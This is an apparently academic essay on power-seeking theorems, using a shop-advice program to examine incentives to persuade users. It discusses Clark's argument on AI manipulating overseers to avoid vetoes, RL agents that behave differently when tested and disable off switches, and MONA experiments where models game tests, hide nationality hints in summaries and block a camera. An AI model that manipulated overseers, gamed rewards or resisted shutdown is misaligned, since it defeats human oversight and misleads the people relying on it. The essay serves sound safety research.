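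If we apply Turner and colleagues' definition of power to whoever chooses the message, a more compliant owner gives the chooser more power. With independent uniform values, the best recommendation is worth $(7 + 5t)/14$ on average when the owner follows every plan with probability $t$. This is 0.5 if she never complies, 0.68 if she complies half the time, and 0.86 if she always does.

It also means that an owner's reluctance may not last. If she follows only a third of the plans that call for expansion, a program that takes her responses into account will seldom recommend it. But if some wording could raise $c$ from 1/3 to 1, expansion would again be the best recommendation half the time, and she would carry it out.

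Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove a general version of the incentive. If the adviser always gives the best recommendation for the current level of compliance, the expected return never falls as compliance rises. This is because an adviser with a more compliant reader can match the results it would get with a less compliant one by sometimes recommending what the reader would have done anyway. They conclude that it is always beneficial to try to increase compliance. For the doctors and store managers they have in mind, this is mostly a reason to give better advice and clearer explanations, but the proof holds however compliance is increased.

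Advice can also change how people respond to later advice. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, a 2026 paper on digital treatment programs, models a program that recommends a treatment to a patient every day. Burdensome recommendations and fatigue can lower the patient's engagement, while successfully following the advice can raise it by making the patient more confident. Planning the treatments therefore involves protecting engagement as well as considering each treatment's immediate benefit. That seems desirable in medicine, but in the shop the same calculation could favor a year of unremarkable advice because it would make the owner more likely to accept an expansion plan afterwards.

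### Refusals that correct mistakes

The incentive to persuade assumes, often falsely, that the owner's refusals are unrelated to the quality of the plan. Suppose expanding is worth 1 more than continuing to trade nine times in ten, but 5 less the other time, because the unit has serious damp. The program can't tell which case it is in, but the owner would notice the damp on a visit.

If the recommendation is worded plainly and she visits and decides for herself, it gains 0.9 on average. If persuasive wording makes her sign without looking, it gains only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A program that modelled this correctly would score the plain version above the persuasive one, and a version that told her to check for damp higher still. If she instead refused the plain version at random half the time, it would gain 0.2 and the persuasive one 0.4, so the program would score the persuasive version higher.

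Real refusals seem to be a mixture of mistakes and informed corrections. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.77% overall. But the overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage, where the merchants probably knew things that the tool didn't. In another study they cite, warehouse workers at Alibaba packed some orders into smaller boxes than an algorithm recommended, because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress.

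Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes this distinction the main condition of an argument about human oversight. Clark considers a system pursuing a goal that people can revoke at any time. If $X^*$ is how much of the goal the system would expect to achieve without a veto, $v$ is the probability that people use the veto, and $L$ is the expected loss when they do, then the system expects to achieve

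$$X^* - vL.$$

A lower $v$ is better for any goal with positive $L$. Clark's claim covers "settled" systems, which assign no value to the chance that an intervention will correct a mistake about the goal or in its execution. The claim also assumes that people's ability to intervene, the resources they supply, and the loss from each intervention stay fixed.

The claim is sound, but Clark admits that with all its conditions attached it is nearly true by definition. The conditions also exclude the simplest adviser, a program that prints one plan and stops. Clark restricts the claim to goals that require the system to keep operating and leaves out goals it could complete by delegation, as this program does. The arithmetic still fits, though. Replacing $X^*$ with the value of the plan, $v$ with the probability of refusal, and $L$ with $r(x) - r(d)$ gives the formula for persuasive wording. In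 the case of the damp in the unit next door, the owner's refusals do correct mistakes, so a program that took this into account would not be settled in Clark's sense.

Clark is careful to call the result an incentive and not a prediction, because reducing the chance of a veto can have costs. The paper compares accepting the veto with three ways of reducing it, which are becoming indispensable, influencing people, and removing them or their ability to intervene. Leaving out the cost of the attempt itself, influence pays when

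$$q\,\Delta > p\,(d' - vL),$$

where $q$ is the probability that it works, $\Delta$ is the gain if it does, $p$ is the probability that it provokes an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and $d'$ is the loss from such an intervention.

For example, suppose a plan is worth 1 more than the default and the owner follows it half the time, so $vL$ is 1/2. If she doesn't notice that she is being pressured, pressure raises her compliance to 9/10, which adds 0.4 to the expected value. If she notices, she always rejects the plan, which loses the original 0.5. Pressure therefore raises the expected value only if the probability that she notices is below 4/9. The persuasive wording in the earlier calculation was better for 5/6 of the assignments partly because it carried no such risk.

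Clark argues that an objective that includes people's welfare may still leave an incentive to manipulate those who can veto the plan. If the objective counts the welfare of everyone in a town of 10,000 people, manipulating the shop owner lowers the program's score by at most one person's welfare. Manipulation could still score higher if the plan would benefit the town by more than that. Worldwide, Clark supposes that about 20,000 people oversee the leading AI developers, out of a population of 8.1 billion. This part of the argument depends on adding up welfare person by person and on the harm falling only on the people with the veto. It fails if the objective rules out manipulation altogether, or counts the loss of honest oversight as a harm to everybody affected. Clark also declines to estimate how much a system would gain from manipulating its overseers, so the argument doesn't establish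 how large the incentive is.

Clark calls it trust when people stop intervening because they can see accurately that the system does well, and capture when they stop because the system has distorted what they see. Both raise compliance, so an objective that scores only how the shop ends up gives a page of invented accounts the same credit as an equally persuasive page of accurate ones.

### Ranking plans as though execution were certain

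The planner has no incentive to persuade if it scores a plan by $r(x)$ alone, as if the owner were certain to carry it out. A plain version and a persuasive version of the same plan then get the same score, even if the owner is more likely to follow the persuasive one. The planner could still choose persuasive wording, but its objective would not favor it. It would also have no reason to build trust for later advice, since it would score that advice as if people were certain to follow it too.

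People who debate the safety of planning systems have disagreed about whether planning and execution can be separated. Those who think they can be separated imagine asking a system how to maximize paperclip production. If the plan begins by manipulating the operator, the operator reads that step and doesn't continue. They argue that searching for plans that would produce many paperclips if carried out is different from searching for plans that would produce many paperclips if read.

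Their opponents answer that showing a plan to a person is itself an action with effects. A system that models people well enough can use them much as it would use robots, and it won't produce a manipulative plan that it expects the reader to reject. The opponents concede that the two searches may differ in a newly built system. But they expect the searches to converge as people object to the manipulative plans they notice and change the system until it stops producing those plans.

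The calculation for persuasive wording supports the first group's view of what the objective rewards. If plans are scored as though they will be carried out, a first step that manipulates the operator into cooperating adds nothing to the score. The plan might still involve manipulating the bank or the landlord, whose cooperation the scoring doesn't assume. The opponents have a stronger case about what happens to a system over time. If its designers keep the versions whose plans turn out well after people have read them, they are selecting for effects on readers, whatever scoring formula they started with. Selecting for plans that readers approve of raises a related problem, because a plan can also win approval by misleading them.

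Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide some evidence about which training methods have this effect. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in cases where something may change the system's chosen action, as when a supervisor overrides a robot. An owner who departs from the recommended plan fits the same description.

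In an ordinary MDP, several ways of defining the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt prove that they come apart when something modifies the actions. One way is to choose the policy that gets the most reward in practice, which takes the modifications into account. Another is to solve the Bellman optimality equation,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

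where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best action at every later step. The maximum assumes that the chosen action will really happen, and the equation has no term for a supervisor. Its solution is therefore the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on this equation, converges to that policy even if interventions happen throughout training, provided it still gets to see every action in every state often enough.

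In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, the system chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, where the rewards are higher. In both places it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the rewards for 1 extra point. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the system loses 3 points. Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept stopping it. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps whichever policies earn the most reward, learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure is preferable because it makes the flaw in the rewards obvious to the supervisor.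 An operator who reads the first step of the paperclip plan and stops is in a similar position to that supervisor.

Ignoring interventions also has drawbacks. In another test, a robot could disable its off switch to avoid interruption. Q-learning left the switch alone, while the evolutionary algorithm disabled it. In a further test, the robot could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made many of its later moves random. Q-learning drank the whisky, while the evolutionary algorithm avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions will treat damage to itself the same way as supervision.

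The result also depends on what counts as an action. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would have avoided the whisky if the experiment had recorded the moves it chose instead of the moves that took place, because the randomness would then have been part of the environment. The same should hold for advice. A program that learns from records of what owners did and what happened next learns about $T$ and can plan as though people will follow the plan. If the records instead contain the messages it sent, it learns about $T_h$, which includes the owner's response to the wording, and even Q-learning would then favor persuasive messages.

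A planner that ignores compliance retains the full power-seeking tendency. For the reluctant owner with $c = 1/3$, it recommends expansion half the time, compared with 24% for a planner that expects her refusals, and she expands 17% of the time instead of 8%. The advice is also worse. With independent uniform values, following it is worth 0.71 on average, compared with 0.77 for advice that takes her reluctance into account. The loss is small in the shop, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of compliance strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where a policy that would be optimal with full compliance leaves people worse off than no advice, by an arbitrarily large margin.

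## What the plan is scored on

Every count so far has assigned values to endings, such as a closed shop or one half let to a tenant. A designer could also score a plan on its wording, on a reader's opinion of it, or on the accuracy of a forecast. Turner's work on the theorems shows that the choice of what to score can remove the power-seeking tendency.

### Three kinds of objective

Turner compared three kinds of objective in a pixel environment. In the smallest version, the agent sees a two-by-two black-and-white image that starts all black. At each of 50 steps, it picks one pixel to flip and then observes the image. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and the image never changes again, whatever it picks.

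Suppose the objective gives a value to each observation history, meaning the whole sequence of images. Dying leaves one possible history. If the agent flips pixel 2 instead, it has 49 more choices among four pixels, and every series of choices produces a different sequence of images. That makes $4^{49}$ histories, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. By the same swaps as before, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as dying in at least

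$$\frac{4^{49}}{4^{49}+1}$$

of the variants of any objective.

The tendency is much weaker if the objective gives values to states and the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future in which the last image stays on the screen. Only the last image then matters. Turner counts 16 possible last images for an agent that survives and one for an agent that dies, which gives a bound of 16/17. (Fifty single flips can only produce the eight images with an even number of white pixels, so the bound should be 8/9.) Survival is still favored, but the enormous number of histories that end in the same image now count only once.

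An objective can also give values to action-observation histories, which record what the agent picked as well as what it saw. A dead agent can go on picking pixels, and its picks are recorded even though they change nothing on the screen, so dying leaves $4^{49}$ histories too. The histories that begin with dying can therefore be paired one-to-one with those that begin with flipping pixel 2. Swapping the values within each pair shows that exactly as many variants favor dying as favor flipping pixel 2. If all the values are different, each of the four first moves is best in a quarter of the variants. Turner remarks that the best behavior for such objectives would tend to look like random twitching.

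In the shop example, expanding has an advantage over closing because it leads to more endings that can be swapped with closing's. No first move has this advantage when every first move has the same number of continuations and the objective can value each continuation separately.

The same effect appears in computer chess. Beal and Smith gave a chess program an evaluation function that assigned random values to positions, and found that it still played better the further it searched ahead. A program that looks many moves ahead for the highest random number will usually find it where there are the most positions, so it tends to keep its pieces mobile, which is good chess. A program that looks only one move ahead compares its available moves directly and has no such tendency.

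### Plans scored as text

Suppose a plan for the shop consists of a first step (close, stay or expand) and one of two second lines, "review this in a year" or "tell nobody yet", which makes six possible texts. If the objective gives each text its own value, regardless of what the owner does next, each first step is best in 240 of the 720 ways to assign six different values to the texts. With a thousand possible second lines, or a page of free text instead, each first step would still be best in a third of the assignments. Some of those pages would be nonsense, such as a plan to close for good and then hire staff, but they count as much as any other text.

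Ignoring outcomes removes the tendency only if the same number of texts begin with each option. If the program prints only plans that somebody could carry out, with one text for each ending, then one text begins with closing, two with staying and three with expanding. The counts are again 120, 240 and 360, even though the objective still depends only on the text.

An objective over outcomes can lose the tendency in a similar way. Turner points out that if each observation includes the agent's previous action, an objective over observations can express everything that an objective over actions and observations can. Suppose the owner files every plan she receives. "Closed, with plan A in the drawer" and "closed, with plan B in the drawer" are then different outcomes. An objective that could value them differently would again favor each first step in a third of the assignments, provided that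 each step can begin the same number of plans.

An adviser that ranks plans is useful only if its scores depend on what the plans would do, not on arbitrary features of their wording. People usually arrange this by having somebody rate the plans.

### Ratings before and after execution

Suppose the owner's accountant rates each plan before the owner carries it out, and the program's score is that rating, which stays the same even if the shop later fails. If the accountant correctly forecasts how every plan ends and rates each plan by the value of its ending, the plans rank the same as if the program were scored on the endings, so expanding is best in half the assignments.

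A less capable accountant gives different results. Suppose this one can foresee how plans for the small shop will end but has no idea which of the three endings an expansion will lead to. Every plan to expand then gets the same rating, the average $A$ of the three values. With independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, expanding gets the best rating only if $A$ exceeds the other three values, which has probability

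$$\mathbb{E}\left[A^3\right] = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Closing gets the best rating more often than that, with probability 5/18, even though the accountant isn't biased against expansion. An average of three values is rarely as high as the best of them, and the accountant can't tell which plan leads to the best one.

Both the accountant's foresight and their preferences matter. If they foresee everything but give the lowest possible rating to any plan that includes a tenant, expanding has only two endings that can win, the same number as staying.

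Suppose the owner rates the plan herself, a year after carrying it out. If her ratings reflect how things turned out, the counts for endings apply again. They may become more lopsided, because an owner who has closed her shop probably won't leave a review. If the program treats a missing review as the worst possible one, closing is never best, and each of the other five endings is best in a fifth of the assignments.

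| What the program's score depends on | Close is best | Stay is best | Expand is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with equally many continuations | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The ending | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| An advance rating, with expansions hard to foresee | 28% | 56% | 17% |
| A later rating, with a missing one counted as worst | 0% | 40% | 60% |

A later rating also gives the plan a year to affect the person who will rate it. A plan would score well if it postponed a loss until just after the review, or if it left the owner with no accounts except the program's own. An advance rating can be influenced only through the text of the plan. Misleading wording can still win a good rating, just as it can raise compliance, but all of it is on the page when the accountant reads the plan.

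### Answers scored on accuracy

Some advisers only answer questions, and their designers can score them on whether their answers are correct. When giving an answer can't change whether it is correct, this scoring gives the adviser no reason to influence anything. For example, whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid doesn't depend on what people do after reading it.

Forecasts are different if people read them. Suppose the program states a probability $q$ that the shop will close this year, and its penalty is $(q-1)^2$ if the shop closes and $q^2$ if it doesn't. The true probability is 20%. If the program says so and nobody reacts, its expected penalty is

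$$0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16.$$

If it instead forecasts that closure is certain, the bank hears the forecast, withdraws the overdraft and forces the shop to close. The penalty is then zero, so the forecast that ruins the business gets the best score.

Unlike the results about most objectives, this case concerns a single objective, forecast accuracy, which favors predictable outcomes. A closed shop is about as predictable as a shop can be, so here scoring on accuracy favors a plan that reduces the owner's power. In other cases it could favor more control, if control were the surest way to make a forecast come true.

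One remedy is to seal some of the forecasts until the year is over and score only those. When a forecast is sealed, predicting certain closure has an expected penalty of 0.8, and the honest forecast of 20% has the lowest expected penalty. This can't work for plans, because a plan that nobody reads has no results to score.

It also matters whether the score covers one answer or many. A program that maximizes its total accuracy over years of questions could gain from answers that lead people to ask easier questions or give it more computing power, and it would need to keep running. If its score depends only on the present question, none of these would improve the score once it has answered.

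### Training on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of training systems on advance ratings. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that come after it, so a system can learn to do something now that pays off ten steps later. MONA gives an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ credit only for

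$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later. The overseer can think for as long as they like, or commission research, but must not look at what the action actually led to.

The paper proves that an ordinary system, when it chooses an action, has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA system has an incentive to control only the current ones. These include the overseer's approval, so a MONA system may still gain by misleading the overseer now, but not by making the overseer easier to mislead later. For an owner who comes back every month, this would remove the program's incentive to keep her subscribing or to build trust for later use, unless the overseer considers those good ideas.

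MONA helps much less when the program outputs a whole plan at once, because the plan is then a single step and the method amounts to having somebody rate it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable harm.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same feedback for both methods in the main comparisons. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged.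 The MONA system earned less training reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.

In another task, a model summarized a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the right answer matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.4. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by making its summaries more or less favorable, so it avoided the penalty and scored nearly perfectly. The MONA system scored close to 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

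A variant of this experiment comes closest to advising. The model in training wrote only the summary, and a second model, which was not being trained, read it and made the decision. Approval for the summary depended on how that decision turned out, just as a program is scored on results when its owner rates its plans a year later. The first model learned to slant its summaries so that the second would in effect decide by nationality. This manipulation came back even though MONA still limited credit to a single step.

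The remaining task was a small grid world where the system was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the system could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Using the released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the ordinary system cheated in 91.5% of cases and did what its designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

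Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from examples. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since a system that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might have improved performance or brought the cheating back.

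### How much the overseer can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the future under an optimal policy, the MONA system also learns an optimal policy. For the shop, expanding would then be the best first step in 360 assignments, as it is for an agent. Training one step at a time therefore doesn't remove the tendency to seek power if the overseer has perfect foresight and approves of whatever serves the objective.

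The other theorem concerns approval based on what an expert would do next. The MONA system then does at least as well as the expert. Suppose the expert would always keep the small shop trading and always rent out half of the larger one. Each first step then leads to a single ending in the expert's forecast, so each is best in a third of the assignments. The larger shop's other two endings add nothing to the approval, because the expert would never choose them.

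Farquhar and colleagues list other ways to construct approval that fall between these two and the real outcome. An overseer could consult a prediction market, where traders bet on how an action will turn out. But if the market forecasts the reward, traders might notice the hints about nationality in a loan summary and bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. An overseer who waits for the real outcome and rates the action by it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect that depending more on outcomes will generally bring higher measured rewards and less safety.

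### Whether hard problems require results

Limiting a planner to what an overseer can foresee can rule out good plans that the overseer wouldn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to the experts watching but turned out to be brilliant. They say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to get with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

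Ngo had already made a more general objection to this kind of training. The best possible approval for an action is its true long-run value, so an overseer who could supply that would already have done most of the planning. With ordinary rewards, the overseer only has to recognize a good result. Ngo doubted that anyone could train a system to play Go better than people without assigning values to outcomes. If that is right, a planner that can solve problems people can't must be judged by results at some point, and the theorems apply to it.

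In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes expects the method's performance loss to be "super high" for very advanced systems. Byrnes compares such a system to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email without sending it. The employee cares about the project only as far as the boss can anticipate what the email would do. If a step depends on months of earlier work, checking it could take the boss about as long as redoing that work. Byrnes still agrees that the method avoids reinforcing power-seeking in the real world, because the training signal never depends on real consequences. The system would still learn to write persuasive and eventually misleading explanations for its auditors, but Byrnes considers this much less dangerous than learning to get their help in escaping.

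Defenders of approval reply that judging a step is usually easier than thinking of it, and that the overseer needn't be one unaided person. A team could spend a month on a single rating, or two AI systems could argue for and against a step in front of a judge. For some hard problems, nobody can wait for results. Ought, a research organization that favors supervising how a system reasons, gives long-range forecasting and policy decisions as examples.

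The overseer can also learn from the results of earlier projects. An accountant who has seen fifty shops expand will use that experience to rate the fifty-first plan, even though the rating doesn't depend on how that plan turns out. I think this answers part of the objection, since human experts in most fields also use what they learned from past results to judge proposals in advance. But it doesn't help with plans unlike any the overseer has seen, and the hardest problems probably need such plans.

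The approach excludes unforeseen ways of gaining power, along with unforeseen brilliant ideas, but it allows any power-seeking plan whose advantages are easy to see. For example, an accountant can easily see why a shop owner might want the unit next door. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that approval keeps the method competitive because a system can still gain by carrying out long plans, as long as the overseer can recognize and forecast their benefits.

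## Which objectives count, and how outcomes are counted

Expanding is best in 360 of the shop's 720 assignments. This count weights every assignment equally, but real objectives come from designers, training and users, which make some assignments much more likely than others. The count therefore doesn't imply a 50% chance that a program will recommend expanding.

### From a count to a forecast

A forecast needs a probability for each assignment. If $w(v)$ is the probability that the program is working with assignment $v$, then

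$$P(\text{expanding is best}) = \sum_{v \in V} w(v),$$

where $V$ contains the 360 assignments that give the top value to an ending of the larger shop. Equal weights give 1/2. But suppose 60% of the program's customers want above all to keep a small shop trading, and each of the other five endings is the first choice of 8%. Expanding is then best for 24% of customers, staying for 68% and closing for 8%.

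Turner and colleagues grant in a footnote that some variants may be "more empirically likely to be specified" than others. The theorems do give probabilities directly in one case, when the values of all outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Permuting the outcomes then leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The theorem's conclusion must hold for at least half of every orbit, so it holds for that member. Anyone who uses such a distribution for a forecast has to defend the assumption that nobody has a reason to favor one outcome over another.

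A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. If no assignment is more than $k$ times as likely as any other, and the assignments that favor Expand outnumber those that favor Close by $n$ to one, then

$$\frac{P(\text{expanding is best})}{P(\text{closing is best})} \ge \frac{n}{k}.$$

In the shop example, $n$ is 3, so the forecast could reverse once some assignments are more than three times as likely as others. More endings can offset more unevenness, but they can't offset somebody choosing an objective on purpose, because $k$ then has no limit.

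Designers choose reward functions deliberately. Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking when their conditions hold. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. A result that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. The claim that good objectives are hard to choose needs a separate argument.

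### Weighting objectives by simplicity

Turner has considered replacing equal weights with a simplicity prior, under which an objective's probability halves with each additional bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it.

Take any objective for which closing beats expanding. One way to write its swapped partner is to copy the original program and add an instruction to exchange two values. If that instruction takes $b$ bits, the partner is at least $2^{-b}$ times as likely as the original. Adding up over all the pairs gives

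$$P(\text{expanding is better}) \ge 2^{-b}\, P(\text{closing is better}).$$

This result is much weaker than a majority. With $b = 10$, it guarantees only that the objectives favoring expansion are at least about a thousandth as likely as those favoring closure. With $b = 100$, the guaranteed ratio is about $10^{-30}$.

Having many swapped partners doesn't restore the majority. A commenter pointed out that specifying one of $N$ variants generally takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, which makes each variant $N$ times less likely, so all $N$ together are about as likely as the original. Turner agreed and retreated to the weaker claim that power-seeking would be at best a little less probable. The commenter replied that even this was too strong, because the added instructions would need to describe the whole environment to work out which outcomes to swap, which could take well over 100 bits even in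 a very simple environment.

Another commenter suggested comparing power-seeking objectives with the ones people want a system to have. If human values take many more bits to write down than the simplest power-seeking objective, a simplicity prior favors that objective over human values, however it weights other objectives. This is plausible for a system whose objective nobody specified. But if a shop owner asks a program to keep her shop as it is, her request takes fewer words than most others would.

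### Permuted values and actual behavior

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that permuting an agent's values reveals little about what it will do. The example uses Turner and colleagues' eight-state environment, with an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two states in the left-hand room at 2, the two in the right-hand room at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and the upper right state would make it go right instead, and most permutations would keep it running. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the permutations matter only if it could easily have had others, for instance after slightly different training.

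Thorstad doubts this. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't plausible that he could easily have had these values the other way round with different parents and genes. Adding more crimes to the list doesn't make this more plausible. If blackmail is worth −150 and murder −500, some crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, a superintelligent system that learns values reasonably well wouldn't need luck to prefer shutting down to harming people.

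This is a strong objection to reading the count as the probability of bad values. But it assumes that the system learns values reasonably well, which the theorems neither assume nor rule out. It also deals with exchanged values, whereas designers more often leave something out or measure the wrong thing. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. An objective for the shop might count the owner's income and ignore the baker. Neither objective is a permutation of the intended one, so the orbit count doesn't measure how likely such mistakes are.

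### What a question settles

An adviser's objective comes partly from training, which supplies a general way of scoring plans, and partly from the user's question. How much the orbit count matters depends on how much of the objective the question leaves unspecified.

A precise question leaves little doubt about the objective. If the owner asks how to keep her small shop trading, the best plan begins with staying rather than expanding, even though expansion would be the better answer to other people's questions. One critic of the theorems imagined a game that lasts up to a million steps, where each possible goal is to quit at one particular step. At the start, continuing is best for every goal but one, but that doesn't prevent someone from getting a system that quits at step 436.

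Most questions are less precise. Suppose she asks for a plan that will bring in at least £40,000 next year, and all five endings other than closing would do so. If the program breaks the tie with arbitrary values, one of the larger shop's endings ranks first in three fifths of the possible orderings. If it prefers whatever changes least, it always advises her to keep trading. So the count is relevant to what her question leaves open only if the tie-breaking rule treats the five endings alike.

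Under Turner's general condition, the swap argument still works if, whenever an objective that favors staying is one somebody might plausibly specify, so is the swapped objective that favors expanding. Suppose the owner asks how best to sell the business, so the two sales must have the top two values. Swapping each small-shop ending with its larger counterpart keeps the sales on top, so the argument applies. Of the 48 assignments that fit her question, expanding is best in 24 and staying in 24. If she instead asks for a plan that doesn't increase her rent, the same swap produces objectives that contradict her request, so the argument doesn't apply.

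A system that has learned from human writing probably fills the gap in ways that are far from arbitrary. Thorstad tested this with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine that must find a quick cure for cancer gives everyone tumors so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked if it would consider infecting everyone, it refused on the grounds that the goal was to save lives and end suffering.

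A conversation like this is relevant evidence because it is closer to advising than to acting. But Thorstad named the harm in the second question, so the model only had to recognize it. A program that searches for the best plan has to identify harms that nobody has mentioned, as when the owner's question leaves out the baker.

### Objectives built from a few features

Programs usually score outcomes on a few features, such as income or hours worked, so outcomes with the same features get the same score. Turner thinks this rules out most permutations of a realistic objective. For example, a designer might reward Pac-Man for eating dots, but wouldn't assign an unrelated number to every possible screen.

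Turner therefore permutes the weights on the features. In one grid, going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three, but the objective depends only on the shape drawn on each final state. The states on the left have only triangles, while those on the right include a circle and a star. Permuting the weights on shapes guarantees that at least two thirds of the variants favor going right, compared with at least half when permuting the values of states, so using features can strengthen the tendency.

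It can also weaken it. Suppose the shop owner cares only whether she ends up closed, trading, sold up or a landlord, and not about the size of the shop. There are 24 ways to assign four different weights:

| Feature with the highest weight | Number of assignments | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 6 | Close |
| Trading | 6 | Stay or Expand |
| Sold up | 6 | Stay or Expand |
| Landlord | 6 | Expand |

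Expanding is the only best choice in a quarter of the assignments, no more often than closing is. In the 12 tied cases, even a small moving cost would make staying best. The larger shop had a big advantage over the small one in the original count because that count treated selling a large shop and selling a small one as unrelated outcomes.

When features have amounts, the number of endings may not matter. Let the score be $a$ times income plus $b$ times free time, with units chosen so that, across the six endings, each extra unit of income comes with one less unit of free time. Closing gives the most free time and running the larger shop gives the most income. If $a$ is greater than $b$, running the larger shop is best, and if $b$ is greater, closing is best. Each orbit contains one variant of each kind. Closing is therefore best in as many variants as expanding, and staying is never best,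 although it leads to twice as many endings as closing.

Turner gives a sufficient condition for the original results to carry over. Swapping two outcomes and then reading off their features must have the same effect as reading off the features first and then swapping those. This condition fails in a grid where going left ends at coordinates $(-1,-1)$ and going right ends at $(1,1)$. If the objective is a weighted sum of the coordinates, exchanging the weights changes neither score, so all the variants in an orbit agree. They favor left if the sum of the weights is negative and right if it is positive.

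The signs of an objective's weights can be more informative than any count of objectives. Turner considers a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and is rewarded with a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, training should teach it to gather that resource. If all are negative, it should learn to throw its resources away, and losing the game then doesn't reduce its reward. Nearly everyone who asks a program for business advice gives money a positive weight. This is a simpler reason to expect plans that acquire resources, and it doesn't depend on permutations.

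### Dreamland

Thorstad uses an example called Dreamland to challenge how outcomes are counted. Dreamland is a large network of states that replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' environment. The agent can move from any state in the network to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the same theorem that favored the larger room, entering Dreamland is then optimal at least as often as entering either room.

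Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two possible answers, each of which weakens their case. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland. But then the danger is easy to remove, because designers could tell their systems about Dreamland and leave them there. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but defenders who give it must give up the argument from counting. If a thousand similar states are worth no more than one, the fact that shutdown is a single state isn't a reason to expect agents to avoid it.

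The same can happen in the shop example. Suppose that after closing for good, the owner can paint the shutter any of 95 colors. There are now 100 endings. If each has its own value, closing and choosing the highest-valued color is best in 95% of the assignments, staying in 2% and expanding in 3%.

Turner has responded to a related complaint, that the results depend on how someone chooses to describe the environment. For example, someone could claim that the game-over screen in Pac-Man is 5 googolplex different states. Turner replies that the system's encoding of its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of its task, determines the states, so the claim about the screen is a factual one about the encoding, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

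This is a good reply to anyone who merely redescribes shutdown as many states, but Thorstad proposes to build the additional states, so Turner's principle implies the first of the two answers. Dreamland would be attractive under an objective that gives every state an unrelated value, but not under one that values all sheep-counting alike. In both Thorstad's example and Turner's reply, then, the result depends on which outcomes the objective distinguishes.

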